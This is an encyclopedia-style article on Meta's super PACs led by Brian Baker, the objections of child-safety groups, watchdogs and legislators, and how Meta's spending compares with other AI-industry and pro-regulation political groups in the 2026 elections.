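# Critics of Brian Baker's Meta Super PAC and the AI Industry's Political Money

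## Meta's super PACs and the case Meta makes for them

The American Technology Excellence Project (ATEP) is a super PAC that Meta launched in September 2025 to help elect state politicians friendly to the AI industry. Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, runs it with Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm. ATEP is the largest of four political groups that Meta set up with $65 million of company money ahead of the 2026 elections. Child-safety groups, campaign-finance watchdogs, AI safety advocates and some state legislators object to the spending. They mostly criticize Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rather than Baker.

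### The legal forms

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Corporations may fund one, as CIO Dive explained when ATEP launched. In practice, a super PAC buys its own advertisements and mailings, spending that is legally called an independent expenditure. Super PACs grew out of the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, which allowed corporations to spend on elections as long as they act independently of campaigns. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), corporations and very rich individuals have been a major and growing source of election money ever since.

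"Section 527 organisation" is a tax label, and a group can be both a super PAC and a 527. Section 527 of the tax code exempts organisations whose main purpose is to influence elections, though their donors get no tax deduction. Meta's policy on political engagement lists all four of its groups under this heading. Because they work on state races, they answer to state election authorities and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), not to the Federal Election Commission. According to ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*, such a group files a form with the IRS, monthly or quarterly in election years, that names its donors and lists its spending. Only donors who give less than $200 a year may go unnamed. The IRS waives the form for purely state or local groups that already file public reports with a state.

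These reporting duties distinguish Meta's groups from dark money groups, which can spend on politics without naming their donors. Anyone can find Meta's name in the filings, but it may appear there late. Texas records for the March 2026 primary covered only the period through the end of February, a few days before the vote.

### Why the money went to the states

For years technology companies did most of their political work in Washington. By the autumn of 2025, Congress had neither passed a broad law on AI nor stopped the states from passing their own, as Engadget's *Meta launches national super PAC against AI regulation* noted at the time. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, part of President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, did not get enough votes.

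Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland put the number of state technology proposals in 2025 at 1,100, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*. CIO Dive gave the same figure for AI bills alone, so it is unclear what the count includes. It also overstates what companies have to obey, since many bills never become law. Enacted laws are a better measure, and Quartz, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported that 38 states had adopted new AI laws by September 2025. California had come close to a much larger step in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed.

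Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CIO Dive that influence over AI policy had moved away from Washington: "Now the sphere of influence is the state house." Axios added that companies had reason to worry because state legislatures pass bills far more easily than Congress, whose habit of passing very little had suited technology lobbyists. The following spring, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit critical of the industry, told Lee (2026), in *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers*, that federal legislation was still largely stalled and states were making policy.

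### Brian Baker

Baker became involved in Meta's politics through Zuckerberg's troubles with Republicans. In 2020 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave $400 million to the Center for Tech and Civic Life, a nonprofit, to help election offices run safe polling places during the pandemic. The couple considered the gift nonpartisan. Donald Trump, Representative Jim Jordan and other conservatives called it an attempt to raise turnout in Democratic areas, and Republicans came to call the donations "Zuckerbucks".

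After that criticism, Zuckerberg hired Baker to improve his standing with Republican officials and right-wing media, according to a New York Times account that the NZ Herald carried in September 2024. The account gives no date for the hire, but Quartz places it before the 2024 election. One of Baker's tasks that year was to assure Trump and his senior aides that Zuckerberg had no plans to repeat the 2020 donations. At the time, friends and advisers said Zuckerberg wanted to be done with politics.

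A year later Baker was running the main group behind what the Times has called Meta's biggest election investment to date. Unlike the 2020 money, which was a private gift to election offices, the 2025 money came from the company and was openly spent on electing candidates. Baker also leads Forge the Future Project, Meta's group that backs Republicans in state races.

### How the money moved

Meta put in the $65 million in two payments. In August 2025 it gave $20 million to Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California), a committee for California state races. In September it committed $45 million to ATEP, which covers the rest of the country. At the launch, Holland said only that the sum was in the "tens of millions", and she could not yet name the states where ATEP would start.

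ATEP then passed some of its money to two partisan groups, Forge the Future, which backs Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which backs Democrats. Both existed by November 2025, but neither reported any income or spending before 2026. In the first three months of 2026, each took in $2.75 million. Forge the Future spent $1.36 million in that period and Making Our Tomorrow spent $694,332, according to ProPublica's *Making Our Tomorrow*. ProPublica's ranking of California-based donors to 527 organisations lists Meta at $46 million over two years and ATEP at $6 million, enough to cover the $5.5 million the two groups received. That $5.5 million is therefore best read as part of ATEP's $45 million, not as additional money.

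State filings name Meta itself as the donor to two of the committees. In Texas, Forge the Future reported receiving $1.365 million from Meta in February 2026, according to Waltens's *Meta-Backed PAC Pumps Over $1.2 Million Into Texas Republican Primaries*. In Illinois, Making Our Tomorrow's only donor was Meta, which made a single payment of $750,000 on 12 February, according to Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow*. Perhaps the committees named the original source and left out the step through ATEP. Meta paid in either case, but adding the state figures to the $65 million risks counting the same dollars twice.

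The total excludes the $5 million that Meta gave in December 2025 to California Leads, a business-backed committee that gets most of its money from Meta and Google.

Meta later took back $25 million of the $65 million. ATEP refunded $22 million in July and August 2026, and META California refunded $3 million in August, according to *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which drew on a New York Times investigation. That left about $23 million of Meta's money with ATEP and its two offshoots and $17 million with META California, or $40 million in all. A company spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and declined to explain them. Most coverage cites the $65 million Meta put in, which is well above what its groups could spend from that money.

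### What the groups do with it

Texas filings show that nearly all of Forge the Future's spending in the state went through FP1 Strategies, a Virginia consulting firm, and paid for digital advertising, mail and phone outreach to Republican primary voters. The sums Waltens itemised all went to supporting a candidate rather than attacking an opponent.

Across the states, Meta's groups have mostly backed sitting legislators or entered contests for open seats. Most of the recipients in Texas were incumbents, though they got a minority of the money. Eight state House incumbents received between about $9,000 and $38,000 each, or roughly $215,000 in total. Kelly Hancock, who was running for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, received about $495,000, and three candidates for the state Senate shared $520,000. About $25,000 is modest help for an incumbent who may well win anyway, but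 it makes the donor known to someone who will probably be voting on AI bills in 2027, when the Texas legislature next meets and expects to take up AI and data centres.

The advertisements do not always mention AI. Forge the Future's spot for Hancock praised his efforts to keep taxes low without mentioning AI or the data centres that run it, according to the Houston Chronicle's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026). A voter who saw it would have had no reason to think Meta had an interest in the race, except perhaps the sponsor's name, since the Texas committee registered as "Forge the Future Project with Meta".

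On the Democratic side, Making Our Tomorrow registered in Illinois as an independent expenditure committee and made 39 payments there between 18 February and 9 March 2026, totaling $561,032, all to one firm, Progressive Campaign Solutions. Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, chairs the committee. Election law bars a super PAC from coordinating with candidates but not with its donor, so a Meta executive may run one. In California, META California spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor.

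### The argument from a patchwork of laws

Rice made the main case at the launch, warning that a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" threatens American innovation and investment in AI. He said Meta would back state candidates of either party who "embrace AI development". Meta was still referring reporters to this statement in April 2026.

Rice did not explain how the harm comes about, but the reasoning can be inferred. A chatbot is the same product in Chicago as in Houston. If each state defines a risky system in its own way and requires its own tests, notices and reports, the developer must either build everything to the strictest standard or maintain different versions for different places, and both cost money. The burden is heaviest for small firms, which have fewer lawyers and fewer customers to spread the cost over. A company deciding whether to build a data centre also has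 to guess at fifty sets of future rules. Meta says it is investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and that realising the technology's promise depends on policy as much as on investment.

At the launch, outside observers disagreed about how real the threat from state laws was. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told CIO Dive that these laws were becoming a real threat to AI companies: "Companies don't start a super PAC for issues that don't matter." Meta lists his foundation among the organisations it worked with in 2025. Lucas Hansen, who founded the nonprofit CivAI, was surprised that companies were pushing so hard, because the rules under discussion were not stringent. He thought they were preparing for bigger demands. The two views are compatible, since a company can fear future state laws even if today's do it little harm.

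The harder problem for the argument is that the obvious remedy for inconsistent state laws is a single federal law that preempts, or overrides, state laws on the same subject. That law could be strict or lenient and would end the patchwork either way. A friendly legislator in Springfield or Austin cannot pass such a law, but can vote against new state bills or soften them, which keeps the patchwork from growing and also keeps regulation light. Meta's best reply is that Congress has not acted, and that holding the states back is the nearest thing to uniformity available. But the test Rice announced for candidates was whether they embrace AI development, and he did not ask that they favour uniform rules.

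### China and parental control

Meta's second argument is about national strength. Holland told Axios that poorly drafted state laws could hurt the United States in its AI race with China. Baker said that "America's innovation edge is at a crossroads" and that the country needed state legislators who would not cede its technological future to "global adversaries". The strongest version of this argument is that the American lead rests on a handful of companies, most of them with operations or customers in every large state, so one legislature can slow the whole country while Chinese developers carry on. It is more convincing against a state limit on training large models, which would directly affect the race with China, than against a rule on how chatbots talk to children, which would hardly affect it.

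The last of ATEP's three stated aims is to put parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. Meta makes the fuller case on its policy page, where it complains that child-safety laws around the world form another patchwork, one that is cumbersome for parents and protects teenagers unevenly. It proposes a law requiring app stores to check a user's age and get a parent's approval before a child downloads anything. Parents would then deal with one checkpoint instead of separate controls for each app. Meta is asking for a new legal duty here, so it does not oppose all regulation. The duty would fall mainly on Apple and Google, which run the two big app stores, and Meta's apps would be among those passing through the checkpoint.

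### Meta's rules for itself

Meta also publishes rules for its political giving. It says it gives to keep the company's voice in debates that affect its business, employees and users. Its head of global policy oversees the contributions, and a board committee of independent directors oversees the policy behind them. The company says that the personal politics of its executives, directors and employees play no part, and that it makes no campaign contribution in the expectation of getting something in return.

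That last promise may not cover the advertising that Forge the Future or Making Our Tomorrow buys, because a super PAC makes no contributions to candidates. A wider reading would cover it, since Meta counts its payments to 527 organisations among its corporate political contributions. Even then, the promise rules out only a bargain with a candidate. Meta can still pick candidates because they already agree with it, and it says the four groups exist to support state candidates "aligned with Meta's policy priorities".

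## What child-safety groups, watchdogs and state legislators object to

Much of the criticism of Meta's super PACs predates ATEP. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, issued its first statement in August 2025, when Meta had announced only its California committee. Several other objections appeared in *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals* (Nguyen, 2025), published in The Verge on 16 September, a week before ATEP launched. These objections also apply to the later groups, since Meta funds all four. Neither Demand Progress nor any of the critics Nguyen quoted mentioned Brian Baker.

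### Chatbots and children

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Dawn reprinted the story as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). Computing reported in *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* that Meta confirmed the rules were genuine and said it had dealt with the passages after Reuters raised them.

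News of the California super PAC came twelve days later. Emily Peterson-Cassin, policy director of Demand Progress, said in the group's *Meta Launching Pro-AI PAC After Letting Bots Flirt with Kids* that technology companies had let AI flirt with minors and were now "spending millions to support candidates who will let them keep doing this". She was criticizing the whole industry, and one of her examples, a chatbot's messages to a suicidal teenager, concerned OpenAI's ChatGPT.

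A week before her second statement, a New Mexico court released internal Meta documents from a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez. They indicated that Zuckerberg had let minors use chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). In a March 2024 message, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" to turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing "Mark's decision". In her statement on 2 February 2026, Demand Progress' *Zuckerberg Funds Pro-AI PACs After Letting Chatbots Flirt with Minors*, Peterson-Cassin accused Zuckerberg of then putting millions into "super-PACs fighting against state AI laws that could protect kids".

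Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the same documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users, as quoted in Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*. His reply answers the charge about explicit sexual content better than the charges about romance or parental controls. But the evidence on parental controls is second-hand, because it comes from one employee telling another what Zuckerberg had decided. Peterson-Cassin's link to the super PACs is also an inference, and she did not name a child-safety bill that Meta's groups had tried to defeat or a candidate they had opposed for supporting one.

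Even so, the 2024 message is awkward for Meta. ATEP's stated aim is to put parents in charge, and a switch that turns a chatbot off would do that. If the employee was right, Zuckerberg had refused to offer one eighteen months before ATEP adopted that aim. Meta may have changed its position since.

Meta's position on age checks has a similar gap. The company wants app stores to verify ages, but in April 2026 it told the New Mexico court that it would have to withdraw its service from the state if ordered to verify ages itself. Torrez answered that the dispute was "not about technological capability", according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). Meta's case for a single check at the store may still be sound, but it is reasonable to suspect that the company would rather leave the work to Apple and Google.

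### The August 2026 settlement

Four months later Meta accepted stronger age checks of its own in most of the country. On 26 August 2026 it settled claims by 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and misled the public about the risks. That agreement is worth up to $17.1 billion. A separate deal with Texas brings the total to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta did not admit wrongdoing. The trial had begun eight days before the settlement, and Zuckerberg was due to testify.

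The main terms, which needed a judge's approval, limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta must also hide the number of likes, mute notifications during school hours and submit to an independent auditor. Meta (2026) said it would pay about $5.3 billion of the settlement only if YouTube and TikTok adopted similar limits and paid matching sums. It also repeated its call for app stores to verify ages.

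Most child-safety advocates welcomed the settlement, but many wanted more. A writer for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned for age verification, described tears of joy and a sense of vindication in *The Meta Settlement Proves the Child Safety Movement Was Right*. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, called it "social media's Big Tobacco moment" in the group's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026). He still wanted the protections written into law so they would bind other companies and cover harmful features not yet invented. Julie Scelfo, who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, thought the sum was inadequate at roughly 1% of Meta's market value.

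Fairplay, a child advocacy group, praised the night-time block but said the settlement was "too focused on offering parents tools rather than restricting harmful features" (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). That complaint about the settlement applies equally to ATEP's promise to put parents in charge. Parental controls help children whose parents know about them, understand them and have time to use them, while a rule about what the product may do protects other children too.

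The settlement also leaves out the harm that Demand Progress had started with. Torrez, whose state was not part of the deal, told Gioino that New Mexico had won a direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors, and that he had hoped the national agreement would include one. He was already drafting a state bill to extend child-safety protections to chatbots before the settlement. State legislators whose races Meta is funding are still considering chatbot rules for children, which is a better reason to worry about Meta's election money than any in the Demand Progress statements.

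Few child-safety groups have made that connection, at least in their best-known statements on Meta. Steyer's statement on the settlement did not mention the super PACs. ParentsTogether, a family advocacy nonprofit, responded to the March 2026 jury verdict in New Mexico by blaming Meta's "deliberate design choices" for harm to children. Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union (2025), condemned Meta's influence tactics on the day the California super PAC became public, but she was responding to a watchdog's report on how the company shapes debate about children and social media.

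### The threat of a well-funded opponent

Sacha Haworth is executive director of the Tech Oversight Project, a nonprofit critical of the big technology companies. She objects that a super PAC can influence legislators before it buys any ads. She told Nguyen that politicians fear a company will "give hundreds of millions of dollars to help your opponent win", and that pro-Facebook advertising does not worry them. A legislator who fears this may soften a bill or never introduce it, and the change would not appear in campaign-finance reports.

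Haworth thought the timing of the California announcement was part of the threat. It came as the legislature was finishing its session, shortly before the thirty-day period in which Governor Gavin Newsom would sign or veto bills. "It was designed for maximum intimidation," she said. She suspected the message was partly meant for Newsom, since his decisions on the bills would matter in any later campaign.

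One of the bills at stake was SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced AI systems to publish safety protocols and follow them. Large technology companies were already lobbying heavily in California. Nguyen reported that they spent about $2.5 million there in the first half of 2025, and that Google, Amazon, Waymo, Meta and a trade association had together spent $22.5 million in 2024. Those totals cover every subject, so they don't show what Meta spent on SB 53 or what changes it sought. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. If the super PACs were meant to stop it, they failed, but they could still have affected its wording or later bills. Nguyen did not quote two of the legislators best placed to judge that: Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, an Assembly member known for her AI bills.

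A 2026 Assembly race gave other legislators a reason to take the threat seriously. Ada Briceño, a labour leader, had the California Democratic Party's endorsement and, according to her internal polling, a solid lead over her nearest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido. Between 9 April and the 2 June primary, interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him. Most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). Pulido advanced and Briceño did not. She said the money had "absolutely" made the difference. Defeated candidates often blame money, and Meta's share of the total is unclear, but other legislators can see how much was spent in eight weeks, whether or not it decided the race.

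State legislators also have less protection than members of Congress. Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat who also works a full-time job, said 166 of her state's 482 registered lobbyists had weighed in on her data privacy bill, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026). The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

Haworth's own organisation, Tech Oversight, has since published evidence that many politicians are not intimidated. *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, whereas Democrats and their allies ran only two such ads between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight openly wanted the Democrats to win, and its count includes ads about data centres and the cost of living. More importantly, the count leaves out state legislative races, where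 Meta's groups do much of their work. Someone in Briceño's position might not be able to risk attacking Meta the way a Senate candidate with a national donor list can.

Meta's Brian Rice told Nguyen that the company would back "candidates regardless of party who recognize California's vital role in AI development". He also warned that regulation in Sacramento could block progress in AI. Neither point addresses the timing. Meta's defenders could add that all the Texas spending Waltens itemised went to supporting candidates rather than attacking them. But money for an incumbent's challenger also counts as support, and Haworth says legislators fear that kind of spending.

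Some critics go further and allege corruption. In February 2026 Reed Showalter, a Democrat running for the US House in Illinois, responded to news of Meta's $65 million by warning against "corrupt politicians bought by Big Tech", as quoted by Common Dreams. Meta's groups work at state level, so he was not describing his own race, and he gave no evidence of a bargain with any candidate. Haworth also talked of companies trying to "buy off politicians", but her point about intimidation does not depend on that claim, because a legislator can be intimidated without anyone making a threat.

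### Company money and one man's politics

Rick Hasen, an election-law scholar at UCLA, was more concerned with who decides how Meta's money is spent than with legislators. He called the super PAC "a way for [Zuckerberg] to spend the company's money on his political choices". Meta has two classes of shares, and Zuckerberg's carry ten votes each, so he controls most of the votes while owning a much smaller part of the company. Hasen said no single person has that power at Google.

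Hasen found it odd that Zuckerberg had not used his own fortune, as Elon Musk did in 2024 when he put more than $235 million into super PACs supporting Republicans. Hasen inferred that Meta would not be spending the money if Zuckerberg opposed it, but he did not claim to know that Zuckerberg had ordered the spending.

Meta's answer is in the rules described earlier, which exclude executives' personal politics and give a committee of independent directors oversight of the policy. The committee is a weak check on Zuckerberg in particular, because shareholders elect the directors and he controls the vote. The rules also didn't settle who would have the final say over which candidates to back, or whether Meta would use its own social media products to promote them. When Nguyen asked about both, the company said it would work that out once the super PAC was running.

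A better defence than Meta's own is that state AI laws directly affect its business, and a company that wants to influence such laws would normally use its own money. If Zuckerberg paid for this himself, he would be subsidising the other shareholders. On this view, Hasen's objection matters most when the spending moves beyond AI, and he told Nguyen that nothing prevented that. META California's spending supporting Xavier Becerra for governor is a borderline case. A governor signs or vetoes AI bills but also has a say on taxes, schools and prisons, and Meta's shareholders did not invest to take sides on those issues.

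As the super PAC's only funder, Meta could also oppose candidates who favour AI but whose policies would help its competitors. This possibility gave Nguyen's article its title. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, noted that taking on partners would mean giving up some control. Nguyen had no example of Meta using the money against a rival, and the Texas spending is not one.

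### State laws and Doug Fiefia's race

In her February statement, Peterson-Cassin said that the big technology companies had "bought the White House" and were now trying to destroy state laws, which she called "the last line of defense" against AI companies. Congress had passed no broad AI law, so weakening the state laws would leave few rules written for AI. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed moratorium on those laws, President Trump issued an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. Critics see Meta's super PACs as a way to weaken the same laws through the state legislatures.

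A state AI bill can fail quickly without any action by Congress or the courts, as Utah's HB 286 did. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced it in January 2026. It would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and protected employees who reported safety concerns. On 12 February the White House sent the state Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to what it called "an unfixable bill". A source told Axios that officials had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, without suggesting any changes that would make it acceptable (*Scoop*, 2026). Supporters put up digital billboards in Salt Lake City criticizing David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. A House committee had approved the bill unanimously, but it died in the Senate.

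The bill's opponents included the White House, which wants one national standard and whose outline for a federal law would leave some state child-protection rules in place. Dan McCay, the Republican state senator whose seat Fiefia was seeking, told the Associated Press that the bill went well beyond child safety and "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". The Washington Examiner, in *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*, reported that two groups with links to progressive politics had been pushing for the bill. Those links may matter to Republican voters, but they have no bearing on whether the bill's requirements were sensible.

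Peterson-Cassin's phrase is roughly right, but it understates what existing laws can do. The attorneys general who settled with Meta relied on state consumer-protection laws and a federal children's privacy law, none of which depend on a legislature passing an AI bill. Enforcing these laws is slow, however. The states sued in 2023 and settled in 2026, and by then the alleged harm had been going on for years. HB 286 would have required companies to publish their plans in advance.

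A federal law could provide the same protection. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, argued after the settlement that only Congress could set "a uniform national standard" for protecting children online. Her bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, would require every social media platform to prevent foreseeable dangers to children.

Fiefia challenged McCay in the June 2026 Republican primary and campaigned against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" donors, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. It is not established whether any Meta group spent money in the race. Forge the Future, which backs Republicans, had spent $1.36 million nationally by the end of March, including more than $1.2 million in Texas, which left at most about $160,000 for other states. Its tax filing for the period does not break spending down by race, and the primary was then still almost three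 months away. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, a June 2026 NPR report published by Michigan Public, named Texas and California as the states where Meta's super PACs were trying to shape AI policy. The AI money reported in Utah that month came from a different network, Leading the Future. One of its groups reserved $450,000 of television time in a congressional primary, according to Deseret News (2026).

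Fiefia won, and by late November he was headed to the state Senate. He said voters most often raised affordability, "smart growth" and protecting children online. McCay blamed petrol and grocery prices and his sponsorship of a subsidy for professional hockey, while a veteran lobbyist pointed to his push to change the state flag, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026). Two other prominent Republican legislators lost the same night, including the Senate president, who had helped approve an unpopular data centre. McCay's defeat therefore looks at least as much like anger at incumbents as a verdict on AI regulation. Fiefia's win does suggest that a Utah Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win a primary.

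## How Meta's spending compares with Leading the Future and with pro-regulation groups

Two other AI political networks raised more than Meta's $65 million for the 2026 elections, and both concentrated on races for Congress. Leading the Future opposes strict regulation of AI. Most of its money comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action, a nonprofit with allied super PACs, backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Its largest known donor is Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

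| | Meta's groups | Leading the Future | Public First Action and its super PACs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz, its founders, Greg and Anna Brockman, some smaller technology donors | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei, many unnamed donors |
| Money raised | $65 million, of which Meta took back $25 million | More than $140 million, by its own account | More than $80 million by June 2026, by its own account, then $20 million more from Anthropic |
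| Known spending | About $2 million by the two partisan groups in early 2026; about $1.2 million in California for Xavier Becerra | About $35 million on congressional races by 26 October | About $24 million on congressional races by 26 October |
| Level of government | State | Mainly federal | Mainly federal |
| Republican arm | Forge the Future | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Democratic arm | Making Our Tomorrow | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
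| Policy aim | State politicians who "embrace AI development" | A single national framework | Safety and transparency rules; no preemption without stronger federal safeguards |
| Attack or support | Support, in the Texas spending | Mostly support, plus one very expensive attack | Mostly support, plus a few attacks |
| Disclosure | Names its donor | Super PACs name donors but may hide vendors; nonprofit arm need not name donors | Nonprofit does not name donors |

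### Leading the Future's money and model

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, a month before ATEP, and has a similar structure, with a central super PAC that passes money to a Republican arm and a Democratic one. It also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit advocacy group, whereas all four of Meta's groups are 527 organisations.

Leading the Future announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main super PAC reported only $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), according to NOTUS. Four people gave nearly all of the reported money. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave another $25 million.

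*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that the super PAC raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and that the network increased its announced total to $140 million. The super PAC's filings account for little more than half of that total. The rest may include pledges or money given to the nonprofit. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

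Meta had less to spend, but state races are much cheaper. Forge the Future spent at most about $38,000 on any Texas House incumbent, while Leading the Future spent about $8 million against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Meta could therefore reach many more lawmakers per dollar.

Leading the Future borrowed its model from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with the Republican strategist Zac Moffatt, was Fairshake's chief spokesman. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building up a huge reserve, using it to punish candidates who want unwelcome rules, and helping allies or possible allies in both parties. The reserve matters even unspent, because candidates know it is there. Sacha Haworth of the Tech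 Oversight Project fears the same effect from Meta's money.

Fairshake also spreads small sums across races its candidates will win anyway, which rewards loyalty and makes its record look better, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Meta's support for Texas incumbents looks similar, though it may have had other reasons for choosing them. Meta's efforts to punish candidates have been less visible. By the end of June, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates and opposed only Bores, but about a third of the $24 million it had spent went to opposing him, based on figures in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

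The American Prospect (2026) argued that super PACs for unpopular industries avoid their real subject and attack opponents on unrelated issues. Forge the Future's advertisement for Kelly Hancock partly fits that description because it was about taxes, but it praised Hancock and attacked nobody. An early Leading the Future advertisement against Bores was more direct. It warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", Michigan Public reported.

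Leading the Future and Meta both argue against a patchwork of state AI laws, but Leading the Future is better placed to act on that argument because it concentrates on Congress. Vlasto, of Leading the Future, told CNBC that the group wants a "broad, national, consistent framework". NOTUS called a similar phrase an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

Vlasto denied opposing state laws and said his group, Leading the Future, had supported New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. But the group supported the final version, after Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting rules and cut the penalties. It kept opposing Bores, who had wanted a tougher law.

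Meta is not among the main donors that Leading the Future named for 2025. The two operations would also succeed under different conditions. Meta's allies in state legislatures will have less to decide if Congress overrides state AI laws, and will matter more if it keeps failing to act.

### Shell companies, influencers and false accounts

In May 2026 the watchdog Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed an FEC complaint alleging that the super PACs American Mission and Think Big were hiding the real recipients of their money by sending virtually all their payments through shell companies. Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as who gives them money.

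Think Big reported paying 96.8% of its disbursements, more than $6.4 million, to a new company called Lantern Production Consultants, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. American Mission paid 94.4% of its disbursements, more than $4.1 million, to another new company. Both companies registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

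The payments continued after the complaint. By late October, Think Big had reported paying $21.3 million through Lantern, and American Mission $17.4 million through its company, Summit Ridge Media Group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarised Sledge's findings. The services included producing and placing advertisements and giving advice. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the watchdog, thought this mix suggested that other firms were doing the work and might not want their names in the filings.

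Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The FEC had too few commissioners to act on the complaint, so nobody with authority has decided the question. The percentages and addresses are good reasons for suspicion, but they do not show who ultimately received the money or whether the arrangement broke the law.

Two other complaints concern Build American AI. In May 2026 Wired reported that the nonprofit was paying social-media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat, in a campaign whose funding viewers could not easily trace. A month later the Midas Project, a watchdog that follows AI companies, linked the nonprofit to fake social-media accounts. One account, "JonathanDoomer", posed as a critic of AI while posting pro-China opinions and memes promoting violence to stop AI. Build American AI said, without denying a link, that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

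If the Midas Project is right, the false accounts are more serious than the paid influencers. An influencer's viewers may not know who is paying, but they at least hear an argument the sponsor wants to make. A fake critic who promotes violence makes real critics look dangerous, including those who only want companies to publish safety plans.

### Meta's disclosure by comparison

Meta is easier for voters to identify as a donor. Its partisan groups name it in their Texas and Illinois filings, and the initials of the first four words in Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California spell "Meta."

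The filings show less about what the money bought. In each of those two states, nearly all of it went to a single firm, and the filings don't show any subcontractors. Paying a consulting firm for a range of campaign work is common, but the complaint against Leading the Future depends on the claim that its two companies exist to hide the real vendors.

Unlike Meta's tax filings, federal filings connect a super PAC's independent expenditures with particular candidates, so reporters could work out what Leading the Future had spent for or against Bores. Anyone who wants the same figures for Meta's groups has to look for state records.

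### The groups that spend for regulation

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First in 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Public First has a super PAC for each party and a third that works with both. Its central nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

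Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million gift to the group in February, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to organisations on the other side. The company wanted developers of the most powerful models to be more open about the risks of those models. It supported export controls on AI chips and targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it opposed preempting state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards.

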